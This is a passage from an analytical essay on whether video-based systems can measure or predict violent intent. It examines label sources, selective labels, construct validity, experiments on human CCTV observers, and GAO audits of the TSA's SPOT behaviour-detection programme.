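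Developers can instead ask annotators to rate real footage. In *Can We Anticipate Violence?*, Penchala, Mujawar and colleagues (2026) graded clips for risk by hand, using the same kinds of visual, motion and sound cues that their model received. Such ratings depend partly on the rater. In *‘They Saw a Protest’*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues showed people a video of a demonstration, telling half of them that the protesters opposed abortion and the other half that they opposed the US military's "don't ask, don't tell" policy. Viewers who had heard the same story but held different cultural outlooks disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had threatened pedestrians, as did viewers with similar outlooks who had heard different stories. Averaging many ratings would smooth out individual quirks but keep any prejudice that most raters share.

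Playback speed may also matter. *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) found in four experiments with 1,610 participants that slow motion could make violent acts, including a real murder caught on a surveillance camera, look more intentional. *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* found no significant difference among elite officials, but left open whether the same is true of less experienced viewers.

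Researchers have used questionnaires to study aggression in people's gait. These measure what people are willing to disclose about their usual behaviour, which at best is trait aggression and doesn't show whether someone will throw a punch in the next minute. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) noted in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that scores can also change when people are told to impress an employer instead of telling the truth, and that this limits what a test can be said to measure.

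COMPAS, the risk tool used in Broward County, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) object in *Measurement and Fairness* that this definition ignores false arrests and crimes that lead to no arrest. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 US states. The chance of an arrest varied greatly by place and type of offence. For assault and robbery, police generally arrested white offenders at higher rates than Black offenders, largely because arrest rates were lower in areas where more of the offenders were Black.

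This is the opposite of what many critics of arrest data would expect. For drug and traffic offences, however, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest. A model that used past drug arrests to predict new assault arrests could therefore have one bias in its inputs and the opposite bias in its labels. Crimes that nobody reported to the police are missing from these data.

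Unlike the other labels, a conviction usually includes a court's finding about the accused person's state of mind. But the court makes that finding long after the event, from testimony and other evidence that a camera may not have captured, and people who aren't prosecuted never get this label.

Hospitals can use staff incident reports as labels. *Frequency and severity of aggressive incidents in acute psychiatric wards in Switzerland* found that staff had reported all of the severe incidents but only 70% of the mild ones. In *Unheard Victims*, a survey of emergency department staff, more than two in five respondents had been physically assaulted, and most of the assaults went unreported. Staff may also leave out acts they consider unintended. A clinician quoted in *Working With Patients Living With Dementia, Delirium and Behaviours of Concern* explained that "it's not coming from a place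 of harm". A report can therefore already contain a judgement about intent, made by a colleague or the victim. If a confused patient hits a nurse who doesn't report it, the footage will be labelled harmless in the training data.

### One raised arm, three labels

TfL originally wanted its software to detect aggression, but could not get this to work, partly because of the training data it would have needed. It changed the trigger to "arms raised", which it considered common in acts of aggression. Staff who felt threatened could also raise their arms to call for help. PoliticsHome's *Test tube* reports that people often raise their hands in violent situations, for instance to surrender, and that the trigger sometimes produced false positives. An alert could therefore point to an attacker, a victim or neither. The software issued 66 alerts, including some that staff set off in simulations.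 The station had no reported workplace violence during the trial, so the trial could not show whether raised arms precede assaults on staff.

Suppose three developers each have a two-second video of a man lifting a clenched fist above his shoulder, a metre from another man. The movement is identical in all three videos, but each developer gets labels from a different source.

| Source of the label | What really happened | Label | Intent to harm |
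|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's script | Two colleagues act out an assault | Violent | No |
| Rater | Two friends re-enact a boxing match | Violent | No |
| Police record | A man swings at a stranger, who ducks and catches his train | Harmless | Yes |

None of the three labels accurately measures intent. A model trained on labels from scripts would learn the shape of a staged blow. One trained on ratings would learn whatever alarms raters, which might include a man's size or clothing. One trained on police records would learn which blows lead to a call to the police, and that depends on injuries and witnesses as much as on how the arm moves.

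### Agreement that proves little

Ratings can also make a model look more accurate than it is if the raters and the model rely on the same cues. Suppose a developer has 1,000 clips, of which 100 end in violence, and asks raters which ones look dangerous. They pick every clip in which somebody shouts, 60 of them violent and 240 harmless. A model that learns to recognise shouting will agree with the raters on all 1,000 clips, so the developer can report 100% accuracy. When tested against which clips ended in violence, the same model has a sensitivity of 60%, a false-positive rate of 27% and a PPV of 20%.

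Psychologists described this circularity long before machine learning. Cronbach and Meehl imagined checking a test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rates one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because he straightened a blotter on the desk. The test involves counting dots, which may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter. If the test results and the psychiatrist's ratings agree, they probably measure something in common, but their agreement doesn't show that it is rigidity.

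*RiskCueBench* (2026), a set of videos for testing whether AI models notice danger early, relies on human judgement. Its "risk signal clip" is the earliest part of a video that contains enough cues for people to infer a raised risk before the incident. Annotators also list the visible signs of risk, and the benchmark uses their lists to assess the model's reasoning. An attack with no warning that people can recognise would have no such clip, and a model that found a real sign people overlook might get no credit for it.

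Adding more raters doesn't solve this, because people who rely on the same misleading cue will agree with each other. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a measure with others that nobody has properly validated can create "a false sense of security". Their example is COMPAS, whose scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also treat arrests as crimes. A model that reproduces human ratings could still be useful if it monitored a hundred cameras at once, but its value would depend on how well the raters can foresee violence.

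### Outcomes that nobody checked

Real outcomes avoid this circularity, but the people who record them usually check only some cases. A court learns whether a defendant would reoffend on bail only if a judge releases him. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) says that earlier bail decisions "censor" the outcomes that risk tools are supposed to predict. Computer scientists call such outcomes selective labels. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients.

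Suppose guards search 200 nervous-looking people and find knives on 10 of them. They never search the 9,800 people who look calm, 40 of whom also carry knives. Every knife in the guards' records belonged to a nervous person, so nervousness appears to have a sensitivity of 100%, but its true sensitivity is 20% because only 10 of the 50 people with knives looked nervous.

Retraining can entrench the error. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical case in which a model accepts only one kind of applicant, so outcomes are recorded only for that kind, and all are good. Retraining on these cases alone pushes the model to the most extreme setting available, and nothing in the new data can correct it.

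Statisticians can often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it under-represents. This doesn't work if guards never search calm-looking people, because the sample then has no search results for them to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail for selective labels, and propose using experts' consistent decisions to help fill the gaps. This is reasonable if the experts are right whenever they agree, but it is disputed whether that holds for guards who judge strangers by their behaviour.

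A better remedy is to check some people at random, as the US government did when it tested SPOT, a programme in which airport officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the test in 2013. Over 11 months at 43 airports, the researchers compared 23,265 passengers whom officers had selected with 71,589 selected at random. They used the random group to estimate what officers would find if they ignored behaviour. But at the rate in the earlier station example, 10 attackers per million people, a random group of that size would contain fewer than one attacker on average, so random checks work much better for common offences than for planned attacks.

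The SPOT researchers therefore used more common outcomes. The Department of Homeland Security's *SPOT Referral Report Appendices A through E* defines high-risk travellers as people "knowingly and intentionally attempting to defeat the airport security process". The study's proxies for such travellers were fraudulent documents, serious prohibited or illegal items, arrests, or any combination of these, so a drug smuggler counted as a success for a programme meant to find people who intended harm. GAO cites an earlier review for the Defense Department in which a group called JASON objected to treating the discovery of smugglers as if it were the discovery of terrorists.

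### When predictions and outcomes mix

To test a system fairly, its developer must keep the prediction from influencing the outcome. In SPOT, when a behaviour officer called the police, the officer explained what had seemed suspicious before the police decided whether to arrest the passenger. The officer's suspicion could therefore contribute to an arrest that would then appear to confirm it.

Knowledge of the outcome can also contaminate the evidence used to predict it. An annotator who has seen a man throw a punch may go back and interpret the way he adjusted his sleeve as threatening. JASON similarly criticised behaviour detection because observers set no criteria beforehand and decided only after the fact that guilt had caused a person's odd behaviour. The video a system analyses may also contain the outcome itself. Penchala and colleagues point out that an earlier system for recognising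 the run-up to fights analysed a stretch of time centred on the current frame, which could include the start of the fight.

Staff interventions cause a different problem, because a correct warning looks like a false alarm if staff prevent the attack. *Predicting inpatient violence using an extended version of the Brøset-Violence-Checklist* tested a risk score on two psychiatric wards where the nurses knew what the scores meant. The researchers recorded attacks during the next shift and whether staff had secluded the patient or forcibly injected a drug, since either might have stopped an attack.

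Suppose that of 100 high scores, 10 precede an attack, 30 lead to seclusion and 60 are followed by neither. If none of the secluded patients would have attacked anyone, the positive predictive value (PPV) is 10%. If all of them would have, it is 40%, and it could be higher if a calming conversation prevented some attacks among the other 60. The records can't narrow this range. If every seclusion counted as a correct prediction, staff could confirm any high score by secluding the patient.

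The problem gets worse when developers retrain a model on records from its own use. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) expresses this mathematically. Let X be the cues, and let Y be 1 if violence follows and 0 if it does not. The first model, ρ₀, estimates

E[Y | X]

which is the probability of violence given the cues. Once people act on its scores, a model trained on the new records estimates

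E[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))]

which is the probability of violence given the cues and the response to the first model's score. If guards successfully calm men who pace, the new records will show that pacing men rarely fight. The retrained model will stop flagging them, the guards will stop approaching them, and the fights may return. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes the same difficulty in medicine as the "prediction paradox".

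An intervention can also make a harmful system look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a hospital that uses a survival model to allocate treatment and withholds it from the patients who would benefit. Their survival gets worse, as the model predicted, so the model still appears to rank patients well. Similarly, a guard could confront a flagged man so roughly that he throws a punch, and the alert would be recorded as correct.

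Running the software without showing anyone its alerts avoids both distortions, although guards' ordinary work would still prevent some attacks. It also allows some attacks that an alert might have stopped.

### The argument from construct validity

Even a complete, uncontaminated record of assaults would not by itself show that a score measures intent.

1. Nobody can observe an intention to harm directly. People infer it from what others do and say.
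2. A score measures intent only if certain assumptions hold about how intent affects both the behaviour on camera and the label.
3. Agreement with a label supports those assumptions only to the extent that the label is itself a good measure of intent.
4. None of the usual labels is good enough to settle the matter alone.
5. A claim to measure intent therefore needs support from other predictions, which would probably fail if the score measured something else.
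6. Without that support, a developer has no good grounds for calling the score a measure of intent, however well it predicts the label.

The core of the argument comes from Cronbach and Meehl, who defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They argued that when no single criterion is fully valid, researchers have to test a construct through its connections to other things, which they called a nomological network. For example, a score for violent intent should rise when someone decides to attack and fall if he abandons the plan, but it should not rise because the station is hot.

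Researchers also have to agree on what the construct is. Cronbach and Meehl imagined two people, one who used "aggressiveness" to mean only open assault and one who also included repressed hostility. The same evidence could convince the second that a test measured aggressiveness and the first that it did not.

Jacobs and Wallach brought this tradition to machine learning. They call the assumptions in the second premise a measurement model and argue that developers should state and test them before anyone uses the scores. The table applies five of their tests to violent intent.

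| Type of validity | What a score for violent intent would have to show |
|---|---|
| Content | It covers calm, planned attacks as well as angry ones, and excludes play |
| Convergent | It agrees with other measures of intent that researchers have already validated |
| Discriminant | It does not simply track anger, disability or ethnicity |
| Predictive | It predicts related facts that the developer did not build into it, such as carrying a weapon |
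| Hypothesis | It supports well-founded expectations, such as lower scores after someone abandons a plan |

Machine-learning researchers usually hold back some labelled examples and check whether the model predicts their labels. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this check from predictive validity, because the held-back examples have the same kind of label as the training data. A model trained on threat ratings could predict new ratings perfectly without predicting anything else about violence.

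Software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care illustrates the danger of training a model on a substitute for what it is meant to predict. The software used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need, although people with poor access to care cost less. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health, and only 18% of the patients selected by one model were Black.

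The third premise is the easiest to attack, because a measure can become better than the standard first used to check it. Cronbach and Meehl's own example is the thermometer, which people originally trusted because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold. A model trained on human ratings might likewise detect intent better than its raters. But people came to trust thermometers over their own senses because of further evidence, such as consistent melting points and a theory of heat. A developer who claims that a model has surpassed its raters needs comparable evidence, which agreement with the same raters can't provide.

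The argument shows what developers would have to do to justify the claim that these scores measure intent. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so the scores may still contain some information about intent.

### Predicting assaults without measuring intent

A vendor can reply that buyers want to prevent assaults and don't care what the score measures. Cronbach and Meehl accept this kind of reasoning. They write that an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a test with blocks may predict something the employer does care about. If a score predicts assaults, a hospital can use it without knowing why it works. The vendor's reply is sound as long as the vendor stops claiming to detect intent and has evidence that the score predicts assaults.

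That evidence has to come from records of actual assaults, made by people who have not seen the scores. The developer must find out what happened to people the software did not flag, and record what staff did after each alert. Testing at one site is not enough. In *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment*, Menger, Spruit and colleagues (2019) predicted violence from clinical notes at two Dutch psychiatric institutions. Their models had AUCs of 0.797 and 0.764 on data from their own sites, but significantly lower AUCs on data from other sites.

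Cronbach and Meehl argued that people who use tests need constructs to make predictions about new situations, where nobody has measured the relevant correlation. A vendor who drops the claim about intent and offers only a practical prediction therefore loses a reason to expect the software to work in a new kind of place, and would have to test it in each one.

Developers who can't obtain records of assaults can at least check their proxy against the decision users have to make. Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026), in *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, did this for XD-Violence, a public collection of clips labeled for violence, mostly from films and online videos. They asked two annotators, who could not see the labels, whether a security operator would need to look at each clip. One annotator reached a decision on 97 of 100 clips and matched the labels on 95. The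 other reached a decision on 48 of 50 and matched the labels on all 48.

The labels seem to be a good proxy for whether a clip needs attention once violence is visible, although most of the clips were clear-cut and the first annotator was one of the researchers. The labels were less reliable for clips that showed only a threat, which software that anticipates violence would have to judge. The first annotator could not decide about two clips labelled normal, one showing threatening stares and the other a tense confrontation, and the two annotators disagreed about motorcyclists closing in on a car.

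## How well people foresee violence by watching

When people label footage as dangerous or harmless, their labels can only be as good as their ability to foresee violence. That ability also gives a rough idea of how useful behaviour before an attack is for predicting it. Software might do better by measuring movements too slight or brief for anyone to notice. But if experienced observers can barely tell which quarrels will end in a fight, a vendor who says software can do so needs to prove it with records of what happened next.

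### Stopping the tape before the fight

Psychologists test people's ability to foresee violence by showing them closed-circuit television (CCTV) recordings that stop just before something happens. *What happens next?* (Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues, 2004) used 100 scenes from British streets. Eighteen led to fights or vandalism, another 18 resembled those as closely as possible but led to no crime, and the remaining 64 showed various ordinary situations. Fifty professional observers and fifty untrained people rated the scenes on a six-point scale.

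In *Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour*, Crundall and Eyre-Jackson (2015) found that both CCTV operators and untrained students could tell scenes that led to crime from ordinary scenes and from lookalikes that did not. Gestures and body position were particularly useful clues. The operators did no better than the students, scoring 69.5% correct against 72% on the 18 crime scenes and their 18 lookalikes. However, most of the operators were men, and a follow-up experiment left open the possibility that women are better at the task, which could have hidden a benefit of experience.

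*The importance of perceiving social contexts when predicting crime and antisocial behaviour* (Grant and Williams, 2011) describes a smaller experiment with a less encouraging result. Twelve CCTV operators and 12 inexperienced observers watched 24 short scenes, half of which led to an antisocial act. The operators classified 55.5% correctly and the inexperienced observers 46.5%, according to Jarrett (2010), in *Predicting when a crime is about to take place on CCTV*. Neither group did significantly better than guessing, nor did the groups differ significantly, although an experiment with 12 people in each group could easily miss a modest difference.

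Grant and Williams also tracked where the observers looked. The more accurate observers spent more time on the heads of people who were alone and on the bodies of people who were interacting. They were also good at working out who belonged with whom. A lone man who keeps staring at a group may be planning something, and the distance between two people who are talking may show whether the conversation is friendly. If this is right, some of the best evidence is in how people relate to each other, and software that scores each face separately would miss it.

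### Being quick to say yes

Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suspected that earlier experiments had hidden the value of experience by leaving the last frame on the screen. An experienced observer may look at the right person at the right moment, but a frozen picture gives a beginner time to find that person too. Research on drivers had found that when film of a road cut to black, experienced drivers predicted what would happen next better than novices did, but novices who could study the last frame did about as well as the experienced drivers had without it.

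In one study, 30 police officers and 30 members of the public watched 20 clips from Nottingham. Half the clips stopped just before an assault, a theft or criminal damage, and the other half were harmless. After each clip, some participants saw the last frame for three seconds and others saw a black screen. Overall, people correctly identified 73% of the crime clips and 65% of the harmless ones. The police recognised more of the crime clips than the public did.

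That sounds like skill, but an officer who predicted a crime after every clip would recognise all the crime clips without having any. Psychologists separate the two possibilities with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of violent clips that an observer calls violent and F the share of harmless clips that the observer calls violent. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first number, d′, measures how well the observer tells the two kinds of clip apart. Psychologists usually call it "sensitivity", but it differs from the share of violent cases flagged, so "discrimination" is a safer name. The second number, c, measures response bias, the observer's readiness to say yes. A negative value means that the observer leans towards predicting violence.

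Three invented observers show the difference.

| Observer | Violent clips called violent | Harmless clips called violent | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Quick to say yes | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 |
| Says yes without telling them apart | 85% | 85% | 0 | −1.04 |

The second observer is no better than the first at recognising violence, but catches more of it by using a lower threshold, which also produces more false alarms.

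Police officers who watched the Nottingham clips were significantly more likely than the public to predict a crime, whether or not one followed. Overall, the two groups did not differ in how well they distinguished clips that led to a crime from clips that did not. The officers seemed to do this better when the screen went black, as Crundall and Eyre-Jackson had expected, but the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.078).

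Leaning towards predicting violence may be sensible in police work, since officers see more crime than other people and may have learned that missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm. But it is a problem when officers annotate training data, because they could notice the same things in a set of clips as civilians and still label more of them dangerous. A model trained on their labels would learn their threshold for calling a clip dangerous, along with whatever skill they have.

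Participants in the original experiment were also told to assume that an incident was about to occur and asked to choose which of four crimes it would be. Police scored 55.7% and the public 49.6%, while guessing would have scored 25%. *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment* (Adiarte, Carbon and colleagues, 2025) treats this difference as better threat detection by police. The scores show that police were better at naming the crime, but they are little evidence of whether police could tell that one was coming.

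### What ten thousand hours of watching add

The clearest evidence for expertise comes from two teams that used the same 36 clips. Research assistants went through more than 800 hours of British street footage to find them (Peng, Burling and colleagues, 2024, *Patterns of saliency and semantic features distinguish gaze of expert and novice*). Nine clips showed the lead-up to a fight. The other 27 showed confrontations, playful behaviour or neutral scenes, nine of each, and were matched to the fights by location, time of day and number of people. Each clip lasted 16 seconds and stopped before any violence.

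Petrini and colleagues found that CCTV operators were better than novices at telling which clips would end in violence. The test was demanding because some clips showed quarrels that ended without violence or friends who were only playing. Brain scans showed less activity in one region of the operators' brains, which may mean they processed the scenes more efficiently.

Peng and colleagues analysed the eye movements of 11 operators, who had watched an average of roughly 10,000 hours of CCTV each, and 10 novices. The operators were more alike in what they looked at than the novices were. A statistical model given only what a person had looked at could tell operators from novices about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% by guessing. The operators had evidently picked up shared habits, mostly on the job, since only four of them had any formal training in spotting suspicious behaviour.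 But shared habits can be wrong, so the gaze finding alone doesn't show that the operators predicted violence well. The evidence for that is Petrini's result, which came from small groups and conflicts with the much larger experiment by Troscianko and colleagues.

Violence or crime was also far more common in all these experiments than it is on a street. It followed 18 of the 100 scenes in the first, a quarter of the 36 matched clips, and half the clips in the other two. The 800 hours of footage contain 180,000 stretches of 16 seconds, so if the nine fights from the matched clips had been the only ones, a fight would have followed 1 stretch in 20,000. An observer with the average scores from the Nottingham experiment would have a likelihood ratio of about 2. In that experiment, 68% of their warnings would be right, but on the street only about 1 in 9,600 would be. The footage may have contained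 more fights than the researchers used, but even with ten times as many, only about 1 warning in 960 would be right.

A real operator who raised the alarm over a third of harmless scenes would become much more reluctant to do so after a few shifts. None of these experiments measured how many fights people still catch once they are that reluctant. They did show that people are only modestly good at telling scenes that lead to fights from harmless ones. The Nottingham averages correspond to a discrimination score (d′) of about 1, whereas the imaginary station software that caught 90% of attackers and flagged 1% of everyone else would need a d′ of 3.6.

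### Hidden weapons, hostile plans and lies

Violence is relatively easy to foresee in a street quarrel because the people in it are often openly angry. Security staff also want to find people who are trying to look normal, and the results for that task are worse.

Marchment and Gill (2023), in *How robust is the evidence base for the human ability to recognise*, reviewed this research for the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), which the British government funds. Only 11 of the 7,033 studies they screened met their criteria. Accuracy was around chance, and experts were not significantly better than novices. This is a little too pessimistic as a summary of street violence, since the observers in the 2004 experiment did beat chance. But CREST's reading list also covers concealed guns, smuggling and theft, where there may be less to see.

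The review found tentative evidence that three things might help observers. They may do better in a place they know, because they have a sense of what is normal there, but that familiarity would be hard to transfer to a product sold to many sites. Observers also classified people more accurately when those people had been exposed to reminders of security during their tasks. One study suggested that training might help.

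Adiarte and colleagues describe several experiments in which police officers and students tried to detect concealed objects. Both groups were slightly better than chance at telling whether a man in a video was hiding a handgun. When they chose which of two people was carrying an unstable device in a backpack, they were right exactly half the time. In another experiment the hidden object was a handkerchief, and the officers scored lower than the students.

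Many security programmes look for deception instead, on the theory that an attacker has something to hide and fears discovery. Scientists have studied lie detection far more than the prediction of violence. *Aviation Security* (Lord, 2013), a US Government Accountability Office director's testimony to Congress, describes the office's review of four meta-analyses, which together pooled more than 400 studies from 60 years. Three found an average accuracy of 54%, and the fourth found no effects that differed significantly from chance.

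If observers were right about 54% of lies and 54% of truths, their likelihood ratio would be 1.17, so a verdict of "lying" would barely change the odds that the speaker was lying. CREST reports that in one meta-analysis, accuracy was 63% when people could only hear the speaker and 52% when they could only see the speaker. An observer watching through a silent camera also has only visual evidence.

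GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) adds that people trained in fields such as law enforcement were no better than anyone else at detecting lies. Fidgeting, shifting posture and avoiding eye contact had only weak links to lying. In experiments, liars moved their hands and legs less than truthful people did. Many people believe the opposite, and an observer who relied on that belief could do worse than one who guessed.

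### Ninety-four signs at the airport

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) nonetheless based its SPOT programme (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques) on signs like these. It tested the programme at a few New England airports in 2003 and 2004, drawing partly on the methods of the Israeli airline El Al, and began deploying it nationally in late 2006. By 2012 about 3,000 behaviour detection officers worked at 176 airports, and the programme had cost about $900 million since 2007.

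Officers trained for four days in a classroom and three on the job. They learned 94 signs, many of them worth points. Two officers watched the queue for the security checkpoint, occasionally chatting to passengers, and added up the points in their heads. They had about 30 seconds for each passenger. If both agreed that a passenger had passed a threshold, even if they had seen different signs, they searched the passenger and asked more questions, which took 13 minutes on average. The officers referred the passenger to the police if the passenger then reached a second threshold or turned out to have something like a forged document.

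GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) found that TSA had deployed its behavior detection program without first checking whether it worked. TSA had based some of the signs officers looked for on research by Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studies facial expressions of emotion. After reviewing the program's points system and watching officers at work, Ekman told the auditors it was unclear whether the method could work in an airport, because nobody had done credible research on the question. For example, nobody knew how long an officer could watch before tiring.

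The auditors' two reports give these totals.

| | May 2004 to August 2008 | Fiscal years 2011 and 2012, at 49 airports |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers searched and questioned | 151,943 | About 61,000 |
| Passengers referred to police | 14,104 | About 8,700 |
| Arrests | 1,083 | 365 |
| Arrests as a share of passengers searched | 0.7% | 0.6% |

About 2 billion passengers boarded at SPOT airports in the first period, so officers selected roughly 1 in 13,000 for extra screening. In the second period, that screening would have taken about 36 hours per arrest, not counting the time officers spent watching the queue.

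Even the 0.7% overstates how often officers found what they were looking for. Of the 1,083 arrests, 427 were for being in the country illegally, 209 for outstanding warrants, 166 for fraudulent documents and 125 for suspected drugs. TSA identified no link to terrorism or threats to aviation in the immigration, warrant and document cases. Officials did not know whether SPOT had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist.

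By itself, this doesn't show that the officers would have missed a terrorist. Planned attacks on aircraft are so rare that even an excellent programme might go years without a chance to stop one, and TSA also hoped to deter attackers, which is hard to measure. However, GAO found that at least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports a total of at least 23 times. One was flying to Somalia to join fighters there, and another to Pakistan for training.

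These cases are suggestive but are a weak test of the programme. The auditors did not establish whether officers had watched these passengers, and someone flying abroad to train may feel no more nervous at a checkpoint than a tourist. GAO suggested studying the airports' video recordings of such people to see whether they had shown any of the signs. TSA agreed that this might help, but pointed out that it didn't own the cameras and often couldn't get access to them.

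The officers' thresholds varied widely. GAO found that in 2011 and 2012 they referred from 0 to 26 passengers per 160 hours of work. At least 76 of the 2,199 officers weren't connected with any referral in those two years. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation than any other factor. TSA suggested that airports differ in their passengers and in how readily police respond, but it couldn't supply the data to test this. In interviews, 21 of 25 officers said that colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently. A passenger's chance of being searched therefore probably depended partly on which officer was watching, which is another example of response bias.

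### Fifty-two times better than chance?

The government's main evidence for SPOT was the 2011 study that compared passengers selected by behaviour with passengers selected at random. It found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the outcome counted. If these ratios were reliable, they would show that behaviour helped to identify high-risk passengers, at least those with forged documents or smuggled goods.

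But officers knew which passengers had been picked at random, so they may have searched them less carefully. Some of these passengers were not actually picked at random. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. Officials at some airports excluded kinds of passengers they thought it unreasonable to search.

Another flaw in the comparison of arrests was that it favoured the behavioural group. Passengers selected for suspicious behaviour already had enough points to pass the first threshold and might need only a few more to be referred to the police, who alone could make arrests. Randomly selected passengers started with few points or none but had to reach the same total. GAO also found that everyone arrested from the random group had fraudulent documents or prohibited or illegal items, while most arrests in the behavioural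 group were for other reasons, such as old warrants, drunkenness or disorderly conduct.

The study also used records of 247,630 referred passengers to examine which signs were associated with high-risk outcomes. It reported that 14 of 41 signs were associated with at least one such outcome. When GAO analysed the full sample, it found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were significantly more common among passengers without a high-risk outcome. That looks like a serious problem for a points system, since officers would have been adding points for signs associated with lower risk.

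Some of the 20 bad signs may have looked bad only because of how passengers were selected. Everyone in the records had already been selected, usually for having enough points. A passenger who got many points from one sign needed fewer from the others, so a harmless sign could appear to indicate lower risk merely because it replaced a more telling one. The auditors also considered the records too unreliable for this kind of analysis, partly because the database had room for only eight behaviours per passenger. The results for both the 14 good signs and the 20 bad ones are therefore weak evidence.

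A small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country had a better comparison group. Passengers whom officers had picked by behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen passengers to be sent for further questioning, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with passengers of similar physical appearance. They concluded that the original result was due more to profiling than to behaviour.

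Some American officers had similar concerns. Of the 25 whom GAO interviewed, 5 said that colleagues at their airport were choosing passengers by race, national origin or appearance, and the other 20 said they had not seen this. The auditors couldn't determine whether it was happening because SPOT's database had no place to record a passenger's race.

### The government's defence

The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, rejected GAO's 2013 recommendation to limit SPOT's funding. It argued that GAO had overlooked supportive research left unpublished for security reasons, and that most experiments on lying had little bearing on airports, where an attacker has far more at stake than a student volunteer. GAO replied that it had read the unpublished reviews the department gave it, including a classified one, and that the meta-analyses included high-stakes cases such as a police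 interview with an accused murderer. The department was right that few studies had tested behaviour detection in airports, but this also meant it had little evidence to support the programme.

Another argument for SPOT was that officers only looked for fear and stress, and sent the people who showed them for closer screening. They didn't try to identify liars or terrorists. This lowers the standard the programme has to meet, because a search can find a weapon even if the reason for the search was weak. But fear would still have to be more common among dangerous passengers than among people who hate flying or are about to miss a connection. TSA's own strategic plan also said that behaviour detection "must be dedicated to finding individuals with the intent to do harm".

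The two sides also disagreed about how to interpret the RAND review by Davis and colleagues. The department quoted the review's conclusion that there is "current value and unrealized potential" in using behavioural indicators as part of a system to detect attacks. Lord responded that RAND's indicators were much broader than SPOT's and included tracking people's phones and monitoring their online activity. RAND had also considered tiny facial expressions, but analysing a few seconds of video took hours, far too long for a checkpoint.

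Davis and colleagues at RAND concluded that methods for observing behaviour are typically "not reliable enough to stand alone" and that success would depend on combining different kinds of information over time. SPOT was not used alone, since passengers also went through metal detectors and other checks. But they did not judge SPOT's effectiveness, because the necessary information was not public.

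Congress largely sided with the auditors, and in 2015 it withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported its evidence. TSA cut its list from 94 signs to 36, which still included how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. It submitted 178 sources to support the revised list. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of these were things like news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. Only 3 sources provided valid evidence, and they supported 8 of the 36 signs.

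TSA ended the separate programme in fiscal year 2017 and began moving about 2,660 people and $196 million into ordinary passenger screening. GAO noted the same year that TSA had data on the effectiveness of its explosives dogs and baggage checks, but none for behaviour detection. After more than a decade, TSA still had not found out whether SPOT, which it had run on a national scale, worked even a little.

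### FAST: sensors in place of officers

The Department of Homeland Security also tried to automate the idea with sensors, in a project called Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST). As in Project Hostile Intent, machines would detect signs that officers otherwise had to spot themselves.

Unlike an officer watching a queue, automated sensors don't get tired, they apply the same threshold to everyone, and they can detect changes that people can't see. GAO thought research on automated methods, and on interviewing people with unexpected questions, looked more promising than unaided observation, though it was at an early stage.

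But better measurement solves only part of the problem. JASON, which had criticised behaviour detection for the Defense Department, found no scientific evidence that bodily signs of fear or nervousness could be used to infer what someone intends to do. The department's scientists had admitted in 2008 that they didn't know whether people planning a hostile act show the same signs of deception as people who have already committed one. In 2013, GAO still found little research on deception about intentions.

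## Predicting violence from video

Most researchers now trying to predict violence with machines use ordinary video, which needs neither special sensors nor officers watching a queue. Unlike airport screening, recordings often show how a scene ended, so researchers can check their predictions.

### From a frame to a score

*Human Activity Recognition Method for Moderate Violence Detection* (Aparicio Borjas, Elías Nieto and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple five-step system for detecting one person pushing another in the street.

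1. A detector draws a box around each person in a frame of video.
2. A tracker matches the boxes from frame to frame, so that each person keeps the same number.
3. A pose model marks 17 points on each body, such as the shoulders, elbows and knees.
4. The software calculates the tilt of the torso and the angles of the arms from these points.
5. A classifier made up of 100 decision trees uses the angles to label the movement as a push or as normal.

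For three points A, B and C, with B at the joint, the angle is

θ = arccos( (BA · BC) / (|BA| × |BC|) )

where BA and BC are arrows from the joint to the other two points. The formula gives the same answer however large a person appears on the screen. But the software measures the angle in a flat picture, so most angles change when the camera moves, and a misplaced elbow in step 3 becomes a wrong angle in step 4. With a camera close to the people, the system flagged 9% of normal clips as pushes. With a real street camera mounted high above them, it flagged 31%.

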